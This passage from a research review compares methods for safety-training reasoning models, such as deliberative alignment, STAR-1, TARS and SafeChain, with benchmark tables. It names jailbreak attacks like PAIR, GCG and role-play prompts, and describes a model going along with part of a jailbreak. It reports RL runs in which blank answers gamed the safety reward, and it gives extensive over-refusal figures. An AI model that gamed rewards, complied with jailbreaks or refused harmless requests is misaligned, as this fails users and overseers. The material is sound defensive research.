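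STAIR's first stage is also SFT, but it used fewer examples than the ordinary SFT baseline and no jailbreak prompts, while the baseline trained on 3,000 of them. It still held up better against jailbreaks, though it did worse on XSTest's plain harmful prompts. The reasoning seems to help most on prompts with a disguised purpose. GPT-4o also wrote STAIR's helpful examples, which probably explains some of the AlpacaEval gain. Asking the original Llama to reason step by step, with no training, slightly lowered its StrongREJECT score, to 0.38.

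### STAIR's reproduction of deliberative alignment

Zhang and colleagues then tried OpenAI's method on two open reasoning models, R1-8B and OpenO1-8B, both built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They used OpenAI's o1-preview to draft safety policies, which they organized by hand. They gave each model the policies along with 25,000 safety-related prompts and asked it to reason over the policies and decide whether to refuse. They kept the responses that refused and fine-tuned the model on those responses and the original prompts, without using RL.

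PAIR and PAP in the table are two automated jailbreak methods.

| Model | Plain requests | PAIR | PAP | XSTest, harmful prompts refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 26.0% | 91.3% |
| R1-8B, reproduction | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 78.0% | 91.1% |
| OpenO1-8B | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 34.0% | 87.4% |
| OpenO1-8B, reproduction | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| Llama with STAIR | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 87.6% |

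R1-8B became almost perfectly safe on plain requests, and its arithmetic performance barely fell. Its safety score under the PAIR jailbreak attack nearly doubled but was still poor, while OpenO1-8B's barely changed. These results differ greatly from those OpenAI reported for o1, which improved most strikingly against jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the models may not reason well enough, the training prompts may have been too simple, or the method may need the RL step that they left out. They tested none of them. The second is plausible because 22,000 of their 25,000 prompts were plain harmful requests.

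The filter is another likely weakness. OpenAI's judge could reject a refusal that the rules did not call for, but this filter kept only refusals. A model can imitate 25,000 refusals without learning to apply the policies and still score well on plain requests. STAIR's better results don't show whether the filter caused the weaker results here, because STAIR started with chat models that already had safety training and added preference training.

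### STAR-1's thousand examples

STAR-1 follows OpenAI's steps for generating data more closely. Wang and colleagues collected about 530,000 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 41,000. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, based on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy contains an objective and rules for when to refuse or respond in some other way. GPT-4o sorted the prompts into categories, and R1, given the relevant policy in context, wrote a trace and an answer for each prompt.

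GPT-4o then scored each example from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant policies and soundness of reasoning, and 2,368 examples got 10 on all three. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000, balanced across categories and sources, then fine-tuned R1-Distill models on the prompts, traces and answers, leaving out the policies. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

Average safety across four benchmarks rose from 45.4% to 93.3% for R1-7B and from 68.4% to 96.1% for R1-32B. Reasoning scores fell by 3.0 points for R1-7B and rose by 1.3 for R1-32B. SafeChain's full 40,000 examples brought R1-7B to only 70.6% on the same safety benchmarks, and a random 1,000 of them did nearly as well, at 67.1%.

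Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to reasoning grounded in policies. That may be right, but STAR-1 also used a stronger teacher (R1 instead of R1-70B), a stricter filter and only harmful prompts. Training only on harmful prompts made the models refuse more harmless ones, and two STAR-1 models answered just 68.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts on average. Adding as many as 915 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones raised this to 78.1% but lowered average safety from 94.0% to 90.3%.

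Wang and colleagues tested the effect of STAR-1's reasoning traces by deleting them and training three R1-Distill models and three ordinary chat models on the answers alone.

| Average safety (%) | Untrained | With traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| R1-7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| R1-8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen-1.5B-Instruct | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
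| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

When trained without the traces, the reasoning models scored 18.5 percentage points lower on safety on average, though the smallest model accounts for most of that drop. The chat models did better without the traces. The traces may therefore help when they match the format a model already uses. A reasoning model trained only on answers gets no safety training for its reasoning, which it writes before the answer. The ablation also removes the whole trace, so it cannot separate the effect of the written rules from that of any reasoning about safety.

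This result seems at odds with SafeChain's, where training on direct answers made R1-7B far safer than training on reasoning traces did. Perhaps 1,000 direct answers are too few to stop a reasoning model from thinking before it answers, but 40,000 are enough.

### RL with and without reasoning in TARS

Unlike STAR-1, TARS uses RL and has no written rules. Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 responses from R1 to harmful prompts. Some of the responses were unsafe. This stage was meant to teach the model to produce varied reasoning that RL could then improve, and they deliberately kept it short. When they trained harder on R1's responses before RL, the final model had a worse trade-off between safety and refusals.

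They then ran RL with GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, on 2,000 prompts. For a harmful prompt, the safety reward came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for several kinds of harm. For a harmless prompt, a general reward model scored how helpful the answer was. Both rewards depended only on the answer, as in OpenAI's method, except that a response with a badly formatted trace got zero.

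In early runs on harmful prompts alone, responses became very short and the model refused harmless requests too. A blank or irrelevant answer is safe, so it can earn the full safety reward. Kim and colleagues fixed this by mixing in ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with SFT on R1's traces, with DPO, and with the same RL on a model that had never trained on traces. All four methods used the same prompts and similar amounts of computing power. They also varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, then measured resistance to four attacks and compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts.

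TARS had the best trade-off, so both RL and reasoning helped. RL without reasoning beat SFT with reasoning overall, which suggests that STAIR's reproduction was weak in a way that its lack of RL could explain much of. Under GCG, an attack that uses access to the model's weights, SFT with reasoning was instead safer than RL without it. When the reasoning trace was properly completed, TARS resisted 94% of PAIR attacks and the SFT model resisted 73%.

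This is the best-matched comparison among the four recipes, but it covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It also doesn't test reasoning over a specification, because TARS doesn't use one.

### The safety tax

SafeChain and STAR-1 appeared to make models safer with little loss of reasoning ability. Huang, Hu and colleagues (March 2025) disputed this in *Safety Tax* and called the loss a "safety tax". They fine-tuned s1.1-32B on either 1,000 harmful prompts from SafeChain, with their reasoning traces, or 1,000 direct refusals with a short, fixed trace.

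| s1.1-32B | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain subset | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Direct refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on the direct refusals left the model less accurate than the Qwen model it came from, which scored 40.8% before any reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy less, but it also improved safety less.

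Huang and colleagues see this as contradicting Jiang and colleagues' results. The results differ partly because Huang's team used only harmful prompts from SafeChain, which also contains harmless ones. The model matters too. After training on the SafeChain subset, R1-32B lost only one point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while s1.1-32B lost seven. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain's traces, which came from R1-70B, were closer to what R1-32B would write anyway.

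In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea by having the target model rewrite the safety data in its own words before training on it. Training s1.1-7B on direct refusals cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, but training on the rewritten version cut it only to 48.7%. Average safety was 99.5% with the original data and 96.3% with the rewritten data.

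The same treatment helped much less with STAR-1, raising accuracy from 40.7% to 44.1%. The tax doesn't depend only on the dataset, though. STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's accuracy by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests, compared with 3 points for R1-7B in Wang and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues used a different model, different benchmarks and a learning rate five times as high.

These findings suggest that the shortcut of training on another model's traces has greater drawbacks than it seemed, whereas OpenAI's model wrote its own. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using text the model writes during training. The model writes this text without a safety instruction, and training then moves its predictions on the text towards those of a frozen copy that is given the instruction. This worked better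 than SFT on fixed examples, especially for the smallest models.

Sun and colleagues' SAVeR², from November 2026, changes the training updates instead. It runs RL on safety and reasoning problems together and computes a separate update direction (gradient) for each, $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for reasoning. When the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety update:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

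If the two directions agree, the fraction is zero and nothing changes. Sun and colleagues describe this as effectively eliminating the safety tax, but the guarantee is only approximate and holds best for small updates. R1-7B's average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. However, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without the projection, that score was 32.5%, so the projection made little difference. The model also refused 48% of harmless prompts across three benchmarks, compared with 35% for STAR-1 and 5% before any safety training. A second version, trained with extra harmless prompts, refused 22% and scored about three points lower on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

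### Beam's use of the method

By late 2026, Reflection AI had adopted the central step of deliberative alignment in the safety training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A model with Reflection's safety policy in its system prompt generates several reasoning traces and answers for each request. A judge model discards those that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, which avoids the one-sided filter in STAIR's reproduction. Reflection then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes on the remaining traces and answers.

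Reflection also adds a step that OpenAI did not describe. Before training, another model rewrites the traces as general thinking about safety principles instead of a recitation of the policy. Beam therefore learns from reasoning that the policy shaped but, unlike OpenAI's models, does not learn to quote the policy.

RL then trains the model on single questions, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tool-use tasks, with five harmful prompts for every harmless one. The judge rewards answering harmless requests and either refusing harmful ones or redirecting them to something safe. These stages produce a separate safety-trained model, which Reflection distills into Beam along with a model trained for coding and reasoning.

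In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are for the finished model, so they don't isolate the contribution of the policy-based traces. Reflection reports that RL raised the safety-trained model's rate of refusing harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The merge then reversed about half of the increase in refusals and most of the drop in compliance.

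## Controlled tests of what the reasoning contributes, 2025 to 2026

Most of the 2025 recipes changed the prompts, the teacher and the filter along with the reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much the reasoning contributed. A model might learn what to refuse from the reasoning traces in its training examples, and writing a trace for a particular request might later help it reach the right answer. The evidence is much better for traces in training than at answer time.

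### What the training traces contain

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind STAIR, trained four reasoning models on six sets of safety data that differed mainly in their reasoning. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, they put 200 harmful questions into 20 jailbreak templates, collected responses, and used a guard model called ReasoningShield to select the safe ones. Each training set had 1,000 of these safe responses plus 100 harmless prompts from XSTest.

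The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, on 50 harmful questions asked plainly and with the PAIR and PAP jailbreak methods.

| Reasoning before the refusal | R1-7B | R1-8B | R1-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| R1's default reasoning | 38.0 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 58.0 |
| R1, told to look for risks | 14.7 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
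| Improved: R1, also told to refuse firmly | 6.7 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Short, from GPT-4o | 7.3 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 12.7 |
| Template, from GPT-4o | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| None | 63.3 | 34.7 | 26.7 | 1.3 |

Training on R1's default responses helped the distilled models somewhat and Qwen3-14B hardly at all. The improved responses worked far better on every model. Long deliberation was evidently unnecessary on these prompts, since short traces mostly did about as well as these improved responses. So did the template, in which GPT-4o only checks the request against eight categories of harm.

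Fifty questions are too few to support a finer ranking. For R1-7B, the template and the short traces differ by five responses out of 150. The experiment also varied more than the reasoning, since the traces came from two teachers and the instruction to refuse firmly would have changed the answers too. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of R1 for the improved traces raised R1-7B's rate from 6.7% to 14.7%, a large increase but still well below the 38.0% with R1's default reasoning.

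R1-7B's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 0.8% to 6.7% with the improved traces and 12.0% with the short ones. Without the 100 harmless examples in training, the rate went as high as 54.7%.

### Weak vacillation

Student models learned surprisingly little from R1's default responses, even though all of the responses had passed a safety filter. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 search the traces for risky patterns and found one that the filter had made more common. In this pattern, which they call weak vacillation, the trace rejects the harmful request but hesitates over the harmless-looking story around it. For example, if a prompt asks the model to play a retired chemist and explain how to make a bomb, the trace might rule out explaining the bomb and then consider whether to play the chemist anyway. A guard model passes such a trace because nothing in it is harmful, but a student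 that imitates it may learn to go along with part of a jailbreak.

Filtering raised the share of responses with weak vacillation from 33% to 66%, presumably because it removed openly harmful responses and left the vacillating ones. To test the effect of weak vacillation, the researchers trained R1-7B on sets of 250 examples. Removing all the other risky patterns brought no improvement, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

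Filtering out every response with any of the patterns would have left only 6.6% of R1's responses, so the researchers changed the instructions to R1 instead of filtering more strictly. SafeChain's filter, Llama-Guard, may well miss the same patterns, which would help explain SafeChain's modest gains.

### Refusals without reasoning

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an empty trace and a fixed refusal, R1-7B stayed exactly as unsafe as before but refused 10.0% of harmless prompts. R1-8B and R1-32B improved only about as much as they had with R1's default reasoning. R1-32B's MATH-500 score also fell from 92.2% to 52.2%.

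Qwen3-14B is the exception. Training without reasoning cut its attack success rate to 1.3%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its mathematics scores hardly changed. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns thinking off, so perhaps this one learned more easily to refuse with an empty trace and then skipped its reasoning on coding problems too.

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a similar ablation on a method in which the model writes its own training data. A frozen copy of the model gets each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse it because it is harmful. Llama-Guard discards unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the instruction. This is close to steps 2 to 4 of deliberative alignment, but with a one-line instruction to refuse instead of a specification.

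The researchers deleted the reasoning from the refusals and kept it in the harmless examples. R1-7B's safety average, which combines harmful responses with over-refusals (lower is better), worsened from 29.5% to 44.4%, about where it had been before any safety training. R1-8B's worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%. In STAR-1's ablation, reasoning models had also done better when trained with reasoning traces. Qwen3-0.6B was again the exception. Its average improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, while its reasoning accuracy fell by two points.

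### Larger teachers and leftover behaviour

The ablations above used only SFT. In April 2026, a University of Maryland study, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, added RL. Its seven teachers were the R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B. Its six students were ordinary chat models, four from the Qwen2.5-Instruct series (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and one small model each from the Llama and Gemma families. The study trained the students on traces that the teachers had written with access to a safety policy, then applied RL with GRPO.

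That makes it one of the fuller replications, but Llama-Guard both filtered the examples and supplied the RL reward, so neither step used a judge that was given the written rules. The student models had also already been through safety training.

Larger teachers were safer on the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students, even after RL. Small teachers more consistently damaged students' general ability. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost about half of its score on ordinary tasks after training on R1-1.5B's traces. Lee and colleagues found that a teacher of similar size can also damage reasoning ability. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data that R1-1.5B had written.

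The Maryland researchers also found that the students kept unsafe behaviour from before the training. For many prompts on which a student gave an unsafe response, most of eight sampled responses were safe. The unsafe ones tended to stay closer to the original model. The researchers measured this by running both models on the same prompt and response and comparing their internal activations $h$ at the last token:

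$$\text{similarity} = \frac{h_{\text{trained}} \cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{original}} \rVert}.$$

Choosing the least similar of eight responses cut attack success rates by 28.2% on DAN (a set of jailbreak prompts), 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. After RL, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. These are relative reductions, so a 35.4% cut takes a 20% rate to about 13%. After SFT, the selection lowered scores by 7.6% on arithmetic and 11.4% on general knowledge, more than the "minimal" loss the paper describes. It gave almost no benefit to models with ordinary instruction tuning, so the leftover behaviour may be specific to adding reasoning.

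Training on reasoning still improved resistance to PAIR, an attack that adapts its prompts to the model's replies. Attack success fell from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 88% to 68% for the Llama model. The study's benchmarks do not cover over-refusal.

### How much the trace changes the answer

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examined reasoning at answer time. The Princeton researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and 2,885 harmless prompts from benchmarks designed to provoke refusals. Four guard models classified each response as a refusal or not.

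The researchers first tested how early the outcome can be predicted. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from each model's internal activations at the first token of the trace. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A probe given only the first word, without the activations, did little better than guessing.

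Prediction alone is weak evidence that the reasoning is idle. A person who read only the prompts could probably guess many of the refusals, and some prompts may simply be easy. So the researchers also cut traces short. For each prompt they sampled eight traces, kept the first 20%, 40% and so on of each, and sampled eight answers from every shortened trace. If a share $q$ of those answers are refusals, their variation is

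$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenting answer gives 0.44. The average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the trace and fell further from there. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it checks whether answers from the same shortened trace agree with one another. They could agree on refusing at 20% of the trace and on complying at 100%. In a separate test of different trace lengths, most of the models tended to comply more as their reasoning got longer.

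Comparing a model's answers with thinking on and off avoids this problem. The researchers sampled 32 answers per prompt in each mode and took the majority outcome, which was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With thinking on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi complied with more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both, so no model improved on both types. Huawei's tests had shown gpt-oss-120b using its reasoning to refuse attacks, and the gpt-oss-20b result suggests that this also leads to needless refusals.

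*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for harmful prompts on four sizes of Qwen3. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

Traces still often look like deliberation. In the Princeton tests, 15% to 34% of them switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. The researchers sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the answers, and about three quarters of the switches happened when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way.

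### Retests of the training methods

Ri and colleagues also retrained the four models with six published safety methods. The table shows the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate, both in percent, for three of the methods on three of the models.

| Safety method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
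| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |

No method lowered both rates on any of the four models. STAR-1 made gpt-oss-20b much easier to misuse, perhaps because imitating another model's reasoning overwrote OpenAI's own deliberative alignment. SafeChain also made Qwen3-8B easier to misuse in two independent retests. The model's attack success rate on StrongREJECT rose from 4.5% to 39.0% in Lee and colleagues' tests, and from 5.8% to 38.3% in *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Evidently, a method that helps a model with little safety training can make a model that already has plenty less safe.

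Lowering both rates is a demanding standard. Before training, Qwen3-8B refused 13.1% of harmful prompts and 6.0% of harmless ones, a gap of 7 points. After ThinkSafe, it refused 69.1% and 44.6%, a gap of 24.5 points. Any shift towards refusing would have widened the gap somewhat, since a model that refuses almost nothing has little room for one, but the model probably also got somewhat better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. With STAIR, the same model's gap shrank to less than a point.

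In the original tests, ThinkSafe's over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%, a very different result from the Princeton team's. The Princeton team used harder prompts, and its retraining made one pass through the data instead of three and adjusted more of the model's layers. The attack success rates aren't comparable either, because Lee's team counted responses that Llama-Guard labelled unsafe, while the Princeton team counted every response that wasn't a refusal, including harmless ones.

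Training details can change these results greatly. When Yang's team retrained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, the model had an error rate of 44.8% on XSTest. Lee's team did the same retraining and got an over-refusal rate of 6.8%.

*TRACE* (2026), by a third team, reports that STAIR caused heavy over-refusal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model STAIR had used. Compliance with harmless prompts fell from 93.2% to 44.1% on PHTest and from 92.8% to 62.0% on XSTest. TRACE's own method, which trains reasoning with RL to resist multi-turn attacks, kept compliance at about 93% on both, so reasoning-based training does not have to cause this much over-refusal.

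### Replies to the Princeton findings

Training on reasoning may itself make the outcome predictable from the first token. If a model learns the rules well enough from traces, it may no longer need to work through them for each request. The Princeton results would then fit with those of Zhang and colleagues, where R1-Distill models needed traces in training but short ones were enough. Ri's team did not identify where in training the early signal arises, though it found that STAR-1 and a related method weakened it.

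Yang and colleagues offer some support. They compared R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B with instruction-tuned models from the same families and found that the internal signal associated with refusal dropped at the first generated token in the reasoning models. Starting the trace with a single safety-related word cut R1-8B's attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5%, so the first token affects what follows. But the drop in the refusal signal could also reflect the distilled models' lack of safety training.

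The point in the reasoning that decides whether a model refuses may also differ between models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal signal drops sharply at the end of the reasoning trace. Qwen3 and Phi, two of the model families in the Princeton study, showed little or no drop.

Some reasoning does change the outcome. Of the swings that had a significant effect in the Princeton tests, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. Yong and Bach's work on self-jailbreaking likewise found that individual sentences can make a model more likely to comply. Effective deliberation is rare in these models, but a training method could in principle reward it.

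Reasoning may also matter more when a model has unfamiliar rules to apply, which the Princeton prompts did not include. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) gave models written specifications for particular scenarios and had them reason over the rules before answering. Models followed the specifications best when they used every step of the paper's three-step reasoning procedure and worst when they used none.

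The four Princeton models had roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the tests covered only single requests. The early signal also appeared in Qwen3-32B, but it is still unknown whether much larger models make better use of their traces.

### Reasoning compared with preference optimization

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared reasoning with preference training as ways of improving on plain SFT. They trained three models from their base versions, so there was no earlier chat safety training to overwrite. One version of each model learned from answers alone, another from answers preceded by reasoning that GPT-4o had written, and a third from pairs of better and worse answers, using a preference method called ORPO.

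Each cell gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, in percent.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 65.5 / 55.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 59.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 51.2 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 34.3 / 47.8 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 44.2 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 35.3 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 / 45.3 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 38.6 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 36.6 / 24.0 |
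| ORPO | 1.2 / 21.8 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 3.4 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 18.8 / 32.0 |

Adding reasoning to SFT improved StrongREJECT scores and reduced over-refusal on all three models. Gemma became far safer on StrongREJECT with almost no extra refusals. OpenAI claimed this kind of gain for deliberative alignment, although the training here used no written specification. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests one possible reason. It reports that safety examples that explain the problem with a request, without stating a refusal, produce fewer false refusals than examples that state one.

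On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, adding reasoning to SFT helped little, and ORPO did much better on every model. The comparison with ORPO is less controlled than the one with plain SFT, because ORPO used about 11,000 safety pairs while both SFT versions used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. The over-refusal scores come from a search for refusal phrases, a method that agreed poorly with human labels in SafeChain's check. Reasoning also reduced Gemma's accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions to between 40% and 44%, compared with 53% to 55% after plain SFT.

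Nguyen and colleagues did not test preference optimization on responses with reasoning, the combination that STAIR had used.
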